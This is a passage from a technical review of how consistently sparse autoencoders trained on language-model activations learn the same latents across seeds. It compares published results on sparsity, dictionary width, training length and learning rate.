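On Pythia, five of the seven designs were most consistent at the sparsest setting, so their consistency could decline steadily as the number of active latents increases, or it could peak at or below the smallest number tested. On Gemma, six of the seven were most consistent at an intermediate setting. The three designs based on TopK were less consistent at both sparser settings, 20 and 40 active latents, than at 80.

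Three related designs all did best at $k = 80$, which is unlikely to be chance even with one pair of runs per setting. The size of the effect is unknown because Song and colleagues report only the best setting's score, and $k = 40$ may have been almost as good.

### How too many active latents could reduce agreement

Song and colleagues propose that an autoencoder with a $k$ above the true sparsity has spare capacity. It can learn near-duplicates of the same feature, or choose among several combinations of latents that reconstruct an input equally well, and the seed affects which ones it learns. Runs P and Q, the invented example with two features 40 degrees apart, show that this can happen without duplicates, because the spare active latent at $k = 2$ let run Q rotate its latents away from the features without worsening reconstruction.

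Lim and colleagues' measurements fit this kind of freedom better than near-duplicates, which they almost never found. They also report that the decoder vectors within a dictionary become less similar to each other as $k$ rises. Latents that rotate outward, as in run Q, would have this effect, whereas duplicates would make the vectors more similar. At $k = 256$, dead latents with nearly random directions could also lower the similarity, so the comparison between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ is more informative.

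Lim and colleagues' main finding is that crowded latents are more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they expected. They measured how crowded a latent is by its mean cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At $k = 64$, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent. Another possibility is that latents lying on related features are close together, while latents that have rotated away from those features are farther apart. Nobody has tested this explanation on a language model.

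### How too few could reduce it

When $k$ is below the true sparsity, the autoencoder cannot give every feature in an input its own active latent. According to Song and colleagues, it must then merge several features into one latent or ignore some.

Merging features reduces recovery, but it doesn't necessarily reduce agreement between seeds. If two features always occur together, a latent for their sum is the best choice from any seed. Seeds can disagree when several ways of merging are equally good. Suppose there are four orthogonal features, each input contains two of them at strength 1, and all six pairs are equally common. With four latents and $k = 2$, one latent per feature reproduces every input exactly.

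With $k = 1$, latents that each represent a single feature would miss half of every input. Latents that represent pairs of features do better, but there are six pairs and only four latents, so some pairs must share a latent. Ignoring biases, dozens of ways of sharing tie for the lowest error, and the seed could determine which one a run finds.

In real text, some features occur together far more often than others. This makes some merged latents more useful than the rest, so different runs could learn the same ones. Autoencoders with a very small $k$ could therefore be highly consistent across seeds and still describe the model's features badly.

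Dead or rarely trained latents could also produce a decline at small $k$. Song and colleagues trained their TopK autoencoders without an auxiliary loss, and PW-MCC counts every latent. On Gemma, with 65,536 latents, the average latent fires 305 times per million tokens at $k = 20$ and 1,221 times at $k = 80$. At small $k$, more latents may therefore have died or had too little training to converge on a direction. The lower scores at 20 and 40 would then reflect unused parts of the dictionary, and the latents in use might agree as well as they do at larger $k$. Without firing rates for the Gemma runs, we cannot distinguish this explanation from merging.

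### Whether the sweeps conflict

The Gemma and GPT-2 results seem to conflict if we compare them by $k$ alone. On Gemma, TopK autoencoders were more consistent at $k = 80$ than at 20 or 40, while on GPT-2 they became steadily less consistent as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. But Gemma's activation vectors are three times as long as GPT-2's, and its dictionary was four times as wide, so the same $k$ is a tighter limit on Gemma. The next table gives $k$ in each sweep relative to both sizes.

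| TopK sweep | Range of $k$ | Share of dimensions | Share of dictionary | Most consistent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 20 to 640 | 0.9 to 28% | 0.03 to 0.98% | 80 |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 20 to 640 | 2.6 to 83% | 0.12 to 3.9% | 20 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 32 to 80 | 4.2 to 10% | 0.20 to 0.49% | 32 |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m | 64 to 256 | 12.5 to 50% | 0.78 to 3.1% | 64 |

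Consistency is highest on Gemma when the number of active latents is 3.5% of the number of dimensions, and on Pythia-160M when it is 2.6%. Both peaks are at 0.12% of the dictionary size. The two sweeps that show only a decline start above these percentages, and the two Gemma settings sparser than the peak, $k = 20$ and 40, are below them and scored lower. All four sweeps could therefore fit one curve, in which consistency rises until the number of active latents reaches about 3% of the number of dimensions, then falls.

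This fits the data neatly, but there are very few points, and no theory supports either ratio. The number of features active on a token presumably also depends on the model and the text. The evidence is stronger for the decline than for the rise. Three groups found the decline, on three small models and with different measures, so it is among the better established results in this literature, at least for TopK. The evidence for the rise comes from the Gemma sweep and a synthetic experiment that measured something else.

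The shape of the curve matters when agreement between seeds is used to choose $k$. Song and colleagues recommend sweeping $k$ while monitoring PW-MCC, and erring towards a value 20 to 50% above the suspected true sparsity, because recovery falls more slowly when $k$ is too high than when it is too low. On Pythia-160M, this method would lead to the smallest value tried. If agreement stays high while features merge, the method would lead to values of $k$ below the one that gives the most accurate dictionary. Choosing $k$ would then also require a measurement that gets worse when features merge, such as explained variance.

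## How dictionary width changes consistency

Widening a dictionary usually lowers the share of its latents that recur in runs from other seeds, but the effect is less regular than the effect of raising $k$. In early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, widening raised the share. The number of recurring latents can also grow while their share falls, which complicates the claim that dictionaries from different seeds diverge as they get larger.

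### Pythia, Llama and Gemma

Paulo and Belrose varied the width of TopK autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, keeping $k$ and the 8 billion training tokens fixed. As width increased, two seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents. They plot this drop without printing the values, and the text gives only the 42% for 32,768 latents. As in their sweep of $k$, the mean cosine similarity of matched latents also fell under every matching rule they used.

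Their argument that feature absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence doesn't apply to the effect of width, since, as they note, absorption and disagreement between seeds both increase with the number of latents. Feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, could have a similar effect. For example, a latent for legal citations might split by country, court or position within the citation, and different seeds might split it differently.

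For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%, compared with 42% for Pythia-160M with a quarter as many latents. The difference may not be due to width, because the Llama model is about 50 times as large, its activation vectors have 4,096 entries instead of 768, and the training text was a different collection, RedPajama V2. Paulo and Belrose give neither $k$ nor the number of training tokens for the Llama runs.

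Relative to the size of its input, the Llama dictionary is narrower than the Pythia dictionary, with 32 latents per dimension compared with about 43, although Paulo and Belrose give a single ratio of 36 for all their autoencoders. If latents per dimension determined the overlap, Llama should have had the higher overlap. The 30% figure shows that a large TopK dictionary can depend heavily on the seed, but not how much of this is due to width.

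Another comparison across models shows almost no drop. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B, using the same number of tokens. PW-MCC was 0.818 on Pythia and 0.790 on Gemma. Because the model changes along with the width, this comparison isolates the effect of width no better than the Llama result does. But it does show that the larger dictionary can be nearly as consistent as the smaller one.

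*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that consistency fell with width in a single model, Gemini, when comparing pairs of dictionaries with the same width but different $k$. The share of latents with a counterpart at a cosine of at least 0.7 was 76.0% at 512 latents, 72.0% at 4,096 and 50.3% at 32,768. Since $k$ differs within each pair, these numbers do not measure seed dependence alone. But the mismatch in $k$ probably doesn't explain the decline, because $k$ differed by only a factor of two in the widest pair, compared with a factor of four in the other two.

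### Nine layers in three models

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders at three widths on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each cell below gives the share of stable latents, then the share of unstable ones.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% / 21.9% | 35.6% / 16.1% | 38.7% / 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% / 8.0% | 44.0% / 6.6% | 43.2% / 5.1% |
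| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% / 3.1% | 47.0% / 3.5% | 43.3% / 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% / 13.6% | 55.8% / 10.9% | 63.4% / 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% / 6.2% | 56.9% / 9.6% | 31.6% / 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% / 6.4% | 52.7% / 7.7% | 45.6% / 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% / 4.2% | 64.7% / 2.7% | 58.8% / 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% / 1.3% | 54.8% / 1.2% | 48.2% / 2.4% |
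| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% / 0.5% | 62.9% / 0.8% | 50.9% / 2.0% |

The stable share fell from the narrowest to the widest dictionary in seven of the nine layers, though by less than one percentage point at layer 10 of Pythia. The unstable share fell in four layers and rose in five. Both shares fell at layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 7 of Gemma, so a larger share of latents were in between, recurring in some runs but not in nearly all.

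Whether extra width raises or lowers consistency seems to depend on layer depth. In each model, as width increased, the share of unstable latents fell at the earliest layer tested and rose at the deepest. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the early layers also had the most unstable latents in the narrow dictionaries, so extra width helped most where consistency was lowest.

The widest dictionary at layer 7 of Pythia is an exception to this pattern. About 30,700 of its latents (46.8%) are unstable, compared with 4.9% and 11.4% in the dictionaries of the same width at layers 4 and 10. A jump this large at one layer looks more like a training problem than an effect of width. Dead latents could cause it, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't report how many these runs had.

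Even when the stable share falls, a wider dictionary can contain many more stable latents. At layer 18 of Gemma, the share fell by 17 points, but the number of stable latents rose from about 11,200 to 33,400. In all nine layers, the widest dictionary had more than twice as many stable latents as the narrowest. A wide dictionary is therefore better for getting as many stable latents as possible, as long as the user can identify them.

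### Too many latents and too few on synthetic data

Song and colleagues tested two mismatches between the number of latents and the number of true features. Each input was a sum of eight features chosen at random with equal probability, and the TopK autoencoders used $k = 8$. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Latents | True features | Match to the true features | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
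| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The two rows differ in both the number of true features and the number of latents, so they are two separate examples, not a width sweep.

With 160 latents for 80 features, the autoencoder recovered the features well, but its latents were less consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity, meaning that different runs can learn different latents when several fit the same feature about equally well.

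However, the two scores in that row average over different latents. The match to the true features uses only 80 latents, one per feature, while PW-MCC uses all 160. If the 80 latents that capture a feature agree across seeds at 0.95, the other 80 must average 0.59 to give a PW-MCC of 0.77. By a rough calculation, unrelated directions would score between 0.5 and 0.55 if the data had 20 dimensions. Most of the extra latents could therefore correspond to no true feature.

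Song and colleagues argue instead that the extra latents are near-duplicates, because their similarity to the true features stays high well beyond the best 80. But near-duplicates lower PW-MCC only if different runs duplicate different features. Suppose there are two features and each run has four latents. If both runs have two copies of each feature, all four latents can be paired well. If run A has three copies of the first feature and one of the second, and run B has the reverse, only two can. With nearest-neighbour matching, all four would still match.

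If real dictionaries contained uneven duplication, nearest-neighbour scores should be noticeably higher than one-to-one scores, but Paulo and Belrose found almost no difference, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim and colleagues found hardly any near-duplicates in their Pythia-70m dictionaries. On the image model DINOv2, Choi and colleagues' TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents had only about three duplicated latents at one of the widths they tried. If spare width causes disagreement in language models, it is probably because dictionaries split features differently, not because they contain copies.

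When there are far fewer latents than features, each run has to leave most features out. Suppose every run perfectly learned a random 80 of the 800 features. Two runs would share eight features on average, or 10% of each dictionary. With 160 latents the expected overlap would be 20%, so widening the dictionary raises agreement in this situation. This might be why width helped in the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, if those layers contain many more features than a narrow dictionary can hold, but nobody has tested this.

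The measured scores for 80 latents and 800 features are weak evidence for this mechanism, because they are close to chance. Song and colleagues don't state the dimension of the data in these two experiments. It can't be 8, the dimension used in their first synthetic experiment, because unrelated dictionaries of 80 latents would then score around 0.75, well above the measured 0.60. It is probably 20, which they list for a later experiment with the same numbers of latents and features and nearly the same scores (0.742 and 0.621).

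In 20 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 features, and two unrelated dictionaries of 80 latents would have a PW-MCC slightly above 0.5. The measured scores of 0.75 and 0.60 are less than 0.1 above these chance levels. The data would need many more dimensions before the scores could show which features each run had learned.

### Why rare features suffer most

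In text, some features are far more common than others. Song and colleagues modelled this by dividing 800 features into 10 clusters of 80. Each input takes its eight features from a single cluster, and the probability of choosing a cluster follows Zipf's law. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the second most common cluster is half as likely as the most common one, and the tenth is a tenth as likely. They trained autoencoders with 80 latents and matched each latent to a true feature to see which cluster it belonged to. If $p_i$ is the probability of cluster $i$ and $F$ the number of latents, the number assigned to that cluster was roughly

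$$D_i \approx F\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34.$$

Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share of the latents. For Zipf exponents from 1 to 2, the fitted $\beta$ was between 1.26 and 1.46.

With an exponent of 1, the formula gives about 36 of the 80 latents to the most common cluster, 14 to the second and 1.6 to the rarest. A proportional division would give the most common cluster 27 and the rarest 2.7. Even the most common cluster has fewer than half as many latents as features, so every cluster in this experiment has too few latents to give each feature its own.

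If the formula also held at larger widths, the dictionary would need about 3,900 latents for the rarest cluster to have 80. The most common cluster would then have about 1,760 latents for its 80 features. A dictionary could therefore have far too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, and widening it would mostly add latents where there are already enough. This is an extrapolation, since Song and colleagues fitted the formula only at 80 latents. They also found a milder skew when they assigned latents to clusters by which inputs activate them.

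Consistency was expected to rise with frequency, because common features get more latents. It did at a Zipf exponent of 1, but it had little or no relationship with frequency at an exponent of 2, where the clusters differ most in frequency. Unequal allocation alone therefore does not guarantee that frequent latents are more consistent.

Song and colleagues also built a larger dataset with 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters of eight, and trained dictionaries of 80 to 10,000 latents on it. Frequent latents were only slightly more consistent than rare ones at widths of 80 and 160, but the relationship between frequency and consistency was clearer at 1,000 and strong at 10,000. They take this to mean that a wider dictionary has enough latents for more of the moderately common clusters.

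Another possible explanation is that latents for rare clusters disagree because the autoencoders saw too few examples of those clusters. The training set had 100,000 examples, and by a rough calculation the 10,000th most common cluster would appear in only about one of them. Every input also combines all eight features of its cluster, so the data determine the space the features span but not the individual features. The experiment therefore can't show whether a wider dictionary would recover rare features more consistently if the data contained enough examples to identify them.

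### Firing rate and consistency in language models

On Pythia-160M, latents that fired rarely were the least consistent across seeds. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the mean similarity of matched latents rose from 0.514 in the group that fired least often to 0.964 in the group that fired most often, while the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09. Mean similarity also rose with firing frequency in L1-trained, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.

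The way Song and colleagues grouped the latents may exaggerate the trend. They sorted each matched pair by the lower of its two firing rates, because a feature that both runs have learned should fire often in both. But if the matching procedure pairs a frequent latent with an unrelated rare one, the pair goes into a low-frequency group and lowers that group's average. Sorting by the firing rate in one run would avoid this.

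Paulo and Belrose counted how often each latent in one run fired over 10 million tokens, and found that the relationship between firing rate and similarity was not monotonic. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. But many latents without a counterpart fired more often than the average latent found in every run.

The two findings are compatible. In Song and colleagues' second most frequent group, which fires between 1,200 and 26,700 times per million tokens, the mean similarity is 0.888 with a standard deviation of 0.157, so some frequent latents could still have poor matches. The two studies also used different parts of Pythia, the residual stream and the output of an MLP, which could explain some of the difference.

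Some frequent patterns may lack natural boundaries. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's runs responded to definite articles and other words common in formal and legal text. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Words like these can be grouped in many ways, and more examples would not necessarily favour one grouping. Paulo and Belrose don't report how often these two latents fire, so this is only a possible explanation.

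Consistency may decline with width partly because latents in wider dictionaries fire less often. At a fixed $k$, a latent in a dictionary four times as wide fires a quarter as often on average. However, at layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia, the widest dictionaries were more consistent than the narrowest, so a lower average firing rate doesn't always reduce consistency.

### Divergence or undertraining

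Paulo and Belrose conclude from their width sweep and the low overlap on Llama that sparse autoencoders "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The claim is reasonable for the share of latents that recur across seeds, which fell with width in their sweep and in most of the layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. It does not hold for the number that recur, since even the Llama runs shared about 39,000 latents, compared with 13,800 for the Pythia pair.

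The share may also have fallen because the wide dictionaries were undertrained. Both width sweeps kept the number of tokens fixed, so the average latent in a wider dictionary had fewer activations to learn from. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, so more tokens would probably have recovered some of the loss. Song and colleagues' results on Gemma and Pythia also fit this explanation. At the most consistent $k$ for each model, the average latent fired equally often in both dictionaries during training, and their PW-MCC was nearly the same despite the fourfold difference in width.

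Some of the wider dictionaries in Gerasimov and colleagues' sweep became more consistent without any extra tokens, so undertraining can't be the only effect of width, and dictionaries don't always diverge as they grow. Layer 18 of Gemma would be a good place to test how much undertraining contributes, since the stable share there fell from 68.1% to 50.9% as the dictionary widened. One could train the widest dictionary on four times as many tokens, so that its average latent fires as often during training as one in the narrowest. Undertraining would explain the decline at that layer if the stable share returned to about 68%, but width itself would be the more likely cause if the share stayed near 51%.

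## How training length and learning rate change consistency

Dictionaries from different seeds usually become more alike the longer they train. Four groups have measured this on language models, and all found it. Their results don't settle whether enough training would remove the differences entirely, but the longest sweep, up to 10 billion tokens, suggests it would not in at least one TopK setting.

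### Agreement rises as training continues

Paulo and Belrose varied the number of training tokens for their TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M while keeping $k$ and the width fixed. The shared fraction rose with training time. The mean cosine similarity of matched latents rose too, under both one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching, so the increase does not depend on the 0.7 threshold.

This sweep is better evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of seed dependence than their sweep of $k$. In a benchmark they cite, absorption gets worse with longer training. If absorption caused most of the disagreement between seeds, overlap should have fallen with longer training, but it rose. Absorption could still cause some of the disagreement if other effects of longer training outweigh it.

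Song and colleagues tracked PW-MCC over all 244,140 steps of their Pythia-160M runs, and it rose steadily for all seven designs. BatchTopK began with lower agreement than some of the others but improved faster, overtook the Gated autoencoder and was still improving when training stopped. The ranking of designs therefore depends partly on when training ends.

Some of the late rise in consistency may come from the learning rate rather than the extra tokens. Song and colleagues start lowering the rate after 80% of the steps, at about step 195,000, and smaller updates let the latents settle. A score taken halfway through such a run is probably lower than the final score of a run planned to end there, so a curve of scores from a single run can exaggerate the benefit of more tokens.

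More training also increased consistency on synthetic data when the dictionary was too wide. Using 160 latents for 80 features, Song and colleagues picked the 80 latents in one run that best matched the true features, then measured what share of these were also among the 80 that best matched another run. That share grew during training, so the runs increasingly settled on the same latents, though never completely.

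The exception is their L1-trained autoencoder, whose agreement peaked and then fell on the small synthetic dataset with 16 features. On Pythia, the L1-trained design improved along with the others.

### From 50 million to 1 billion tokens

Lim and colleagues compared their three Pythia-70m seeds after 50, 100, 250, 500, 800 and 1,000 million training tokens. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. At $k = 256$, it stayed near zero.

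At $k = 64$, 15% of labelled latents were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Lim and colleagues label only the clear cases, so these percentages exclude latents with a match in only one of the other two runs. The percentages also exclude latents that fire too rarely to count as live.

The percentage can therefore rise without any latent becoming stable. Suppose that out of 100 latents, 12 have a match in both other runs, 20 in one and 68 in neither. Latents with a match in only one run are not labelled, so the stable share is 12 out of 80, or 15%. If 20 of the 68 then gain a match in one run, they are no longer labelled, and the share becomes 12 out of 60, or 20%.

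However, most of the rise that Lim and colleagues found is real. Stable latents made up at most 15% of the whole dictionary after 50 million tokens, since only some latents were labelled, and 64.2% after 1 billion. Based on the two figures for 1 billion tokens, about 20% of latents had no match in either run, about 13% had a match in one, and about 3% fired too rarely to get a label.

The latents that recur early in training also look different from those that recur later. Lim and colleagues fitted a classifier to predict a latent's stability from six statistics of a single run, such as firing rate and crowding. When fitted and tested at 50 million tokens, the classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 94% of the time. On the dictionaries at 1 billion tokens, a classifier fitted at 50 million did so about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for one fitted at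 1 billion. Lim and colleagues attribute the drop to the different mix of latents at the two stages. A classifier fitted on long runs is therefore better for predicting which latents of a long run will recur.

### The plateau at 8%

The best evidence that the gains in consistency from longer training are limited comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. In their main TopK setting on GPT-2, they trained a separate set of autoencoders for each budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, with the same number of seeds each time. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

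At 10 billion tokens, about 1,300 of the 16,384 latents still recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. Nearly all of the fall had happened by 1 billion tokens, when the unstable share was 9.8% according to one table in the paper and 8.0% according to another. The next 9 billion tokens reduced the share by about two percentage points at most, and possibly not at all.

If the stable share rises while the unstable share stays level, the group in between must shrink. On balance, longer training made latents that often recur do so almost always, but it had little effect on those that hardly ever recur.

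We would expect this if the unstable latents of different runs are different sets of vectors for the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose. If those sets reconstruct the activations equally well, as in runs P and Q, more training should not move a run from one set to another.

Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the reconstruction loss can even favour less reproducible latents. They built a dictionary from latents that had recurred across many seeds, then trained it on only about 2 million tokens. In the run they show, every latent started with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, and some fell below that during training. They conclude that directions which rarely recur can still be useful for reconstruction. If so, the plateau is not due only to latents that have not finished training.

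The 8% plateau on GPT-2 is for one model, layer, width and $k$, and the unstable share could level off at a different value in other settings. A smaller $k$ gave a lower unstable share at 1 billion tokens. The L1-trained autoencoder had almost no unstable latents, so any plateau it has is probably far lower. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, about 35% of latents still had no counterpart after 8 billion tokens. Even allowing for their stricter matching rule, a plateau on Pythia could be several times as high as on GPT-2. None of the four groups reports a sweep of this length for an L1-trained autoencoder.

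The share could also decline very slowly beyond 10 billion tokens, even though the curve is level up to that point. But if a tenfold increase in tokens changes the share by two points or less, removing the remaining instability by training longer would take a lot of compute.

### How much training each latent gets

Token counts alone are a poor way to compare these studies, because each token trains only the latents that are active on it. A better measure is the average number of activations per latent:

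$$\text{activations per latent} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times \text{L0}}{\text{width}}.$$

For Gerasimov and colleagues' main runs, this gives 1 billion × 64 / 16,384, or about 3.9 million. The last column of the table shows the total divided by the number of training steps.

| Runs | Tokens | L0 | Latents | Activations per latent | Per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, longest | 10 billion | 64 | 16,384 | 39 million | 32 |
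| Lim and colleagues, $k = 256$ | 1 billion | 256 | 8,192 | 31 million | 1,024 |
| Lim and colleagues, $k = 64$ | 1 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 7.8 million | 256 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, main | 1 billion | 64 | 16,384 | 3.9 million | 32 |
| Song and colleagues, TopK on Pythia | 500 million | 20 | 16,384 | 0.61 million | 2.5 |
| Song and colleagues, TopK on Gemma | 500 million | 80 | 65,536 | 0.61 million | 2.5 |
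| Braun and colleagues, L1 on GPT-2 | 410 million | 69 | 46,080 | 0.61 million | not calculated |

Paulo and Belrose do not state the $k$ they used in their main runs. With 8 billion tokens and 32,768 latents, each unit of $k$ adds about 244,000 activations per latent, so any $k$ above 16 would exceed Gerasimov and colleagues' 3.9 million. Short training therefore probably does not explain Paulo and Belrose's low overlap of 42%.

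The number of activations per latent does not explain the differences between the studies. Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of 0.818 with less than a sixth of the activations per latent that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Braun and colleagues found similar features across seeds with the same small number as Song and colleagues, although almost half their latents died, so the live ones received about 1.1 million activations each. Lim and colleagues' runs at $k = 256$ used four times as many activations per latent as their runs at $k = 64$ but agreed far less. Training on more activations may improve consistency within one setting, but it does not make up for a setting that trains badly.

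Consistency also varies widely between latents, which the average doesn't show. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionary on Pythia, the latents that fire least often also match worst across runs. If they fired at the same rate during training, each would have fired only 50 to 1,200 times in 500 million tokens. Latents in the next-rarest group, which has a mean similarity of 0.742, would have fired 1,200 to 27,000 times. Longer training could plausibly help both groups match better.

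A lack of training examples cannot explain most of the unstable latents on GPT-2, unless a few very active ones inflate their average firing rate. The unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 1.8 million times each over 1 billion tokens. That is three times as many activations as the average latent received in Song and colleagues' TopK runs, which looked much more consistent.

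The sweep up to 10 billion tokens could show whether rare latents recur less often across seeds because they get few examples or because they represent something rare. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens gets 1 million activations in 10 billion tokens, as many as a latent that fires on 0.1% gets in 1 billion. If only the number of examples matters, the two should recur equally often. If the rarer latent still recurs less often, training on more text will not close the gap.

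### Learning rate

None of the four main studies tests how the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affects agreement between seeds. Song and colleagues used 0.0003 in all their language-model runs and Lim and colleagues used 0.001, but comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because their models, batch sizes and measures also differ. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Gerasimov and colleagues state a rate when they describe their training.

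A rate that is too low could leave latents near their random starting directions, but these rates are high enough to avoid that. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. A decoder vector of length 1 with $d$ entries can then turn by about

$$\eta\sqrt{d}$$

radians per step. That is about half a degree for Song and colleagues on Pythia-160M and 1.3 degrees for Lim and colleagues. If a vector kept turning in the same direction, it would cover a right angle in about 190 steps in the first case and 70 in the second. Even the shortest of these runs had about 30,500 steps, so only latents that rarely or never fire are likely to stay where they started.

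The learning rate matters more for how precisely the latents settle. Each batch pulls a latent in a slightly different direction, so a high rate keeps it moving around its best position. Suppose a latent ends each of two runs at a cosine of 0.8 with that position, with independent errors. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between the two runs' versions is then about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is too low to count as shared, although both runs found the same feature. With a cosine of 0.9 in each run, the result is 0.81 and the latent counts as shared.

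Batch size also matters. The average latent in Song and colleagues' best TopK runs is active 2.5 times per step, compared with 256 times in Lim and colleagues' runs at $k = 64$, so its gradient is noisier. The lower learning rate and its decay at the end of training should offset some of that noise.

A high learning rate could also kill latents, since a single large step can push a latent's pre-activations so low that it no longer reaches the top $k$. This may be why most latents died in Lim and colleagues' three runs at $k = 256$. Repeating those runs at a learning rate of 0.0003 would be an easy way to check. If most latents survived and agreement rose, the collapse would be weak evidence about large values of $k$ in general.

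Starting with a high learning rate and decaying it over a long period could give more agreement across seeds than using a low rate throughout. Noise early in training can carry a run out of a poor local optimum, and the runs might then end up in the same good one more often. This is a guess, and testing it would require a sweep over several rates and schedules, with the share of dead latents and the explained variance reported for each.

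A high learning rate may partly explain the low agreement in Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments with clusters of features. They used a rate of 0.04, more than 100 times the rate in their language-model runs. The rate presumably stayed at 0.04 after the warm-up, because they list a decay at step 20,000, which is also the last step. If they used Adam in these experiments too, a unit vector in the 20-dimensional space could turn by about 10 degrees in one step, so the latents may never have settled.

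### The order of the training data

Three of the four groups train every seed on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, keep a store of about 262,000 activations and draw 8,192 of them at random for each step, but the draws are identical in all runs. Song and colleagues vary only what they call training randomness, and do not say whether that includes the order of the data.

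A shared data order could raise agreement because the same batches push all the runs in similar directions, especially early in training, before it is settled which feature each latent will represent. The noise at the end of training is also partly the same in every run, so latents for the same feature in different runs drift together. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably contributes to their high mean best-match cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 across four models.

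None of these studies tests how training on different text affects consistency. Braun and colleagues came closest in their early GPT-2 work, where runs trained on different text learned similar features. Agreement therefore does not require identical data, but they trained no comparison runs on shared text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A direct test would compare pairs of runs that differ only in starting weights, only in data order, or in both. Drawing fresh text for each run would be a harder test than reshuffling, because reshuffled runs still train on the same few examples of each rare feature.

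Until someone runs such a test, the 8% plateau is best read as the instability that remains under favourable conditions. Runs that also differ in their data would probably level off above 8%.

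## Which configurations reach high consistency, and what they give up

For each main study, the table gives the most consistent configuration that has a published number. Song and colleagues have two rows because they studied two models.

| Study | Model and layer | Design | L0 | Latents | Tokens | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 8 | L1-trained ReLU | 35 to 44 | not stated | 300 million | decoder match in one other run | 94% |
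| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | L1-trained ReLU | 62 | 16,384 | 1 billion | decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 81.0% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 6 | TopK | 64 | 12,288 | 1 billion | decoder match in both of two other runs | 67.2% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | TopK | not stated | 32,768 | 8 billion | encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
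| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | TopK | 20 | 16,384 | 500 million | PW-MCC | 0.818 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | TopK | 80 | 65,536 | 500 million | PW-MCC | 0.790 |

The table can't show which design is best. Both L1-trained rows come from GPT-2 and every TopK row comes from another model, so a difference between them could come from the design or the model. The scores also use five different measures. Only the last two rows share a measure, and they differ in both model and width.

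Most of the scores can be roughly converted to a common scale, the share of latents with a decoder counterpart above 0.7 in one other run. Leask and colleagues measured this share directly. For the L1-trained autoencoder of Gerasimov and colleagues, it must lie between 77% and 99%. For Lim and colleagues, it lies between 67% and 84%, because a latent that isn't stable has a counterpart in at most one of the two other runs. For Song and colleagues on Pythia, the range is 54% to 83%. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, so their 42% is a lower limit. The L1-trained autoencoders on GPT-2 may well be more consistent than the rest, but the three Pythia results overlap too much to rank.

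Two of the groups trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, so their results can be compared more closely. A latent that recurs in a share $p$ of runs has a match in both of two other runs with probability $p^2$. By a rough calculation, the main TopK runs of Gerasimov and colleagues would therefore score between 63% and 72% under Lim and colleagues' looser rule. Lim and colleagues got 57.2% with the same $k$ but half as many tokens. The shorter training could explain the gap.

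### The cost in reconstruction

On GPT-2, the most consistent design, the L1-trained autoencoder, reconstructs the activations least accurately. At an L0 just above 60, Gerasimov and colleagues' L1-trained autoencoder explains 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK, so it leaves about one and a half times as much unexplained.

TopK reconstructs better at equal L0, so comparing designs at similar explained variance is also useful. In the next table, only the first row has a large gap in explained variance.

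| Pair | Explained variance | L0 | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-trained ReLU / TopK | 0.833 / 0.892 | 62 / 64 | 81.0% / 52.2% |
| L1-trained ReLU / TopK | 0.856 / 0.862 | 91 / 32 | 76.4% / 61.9% |
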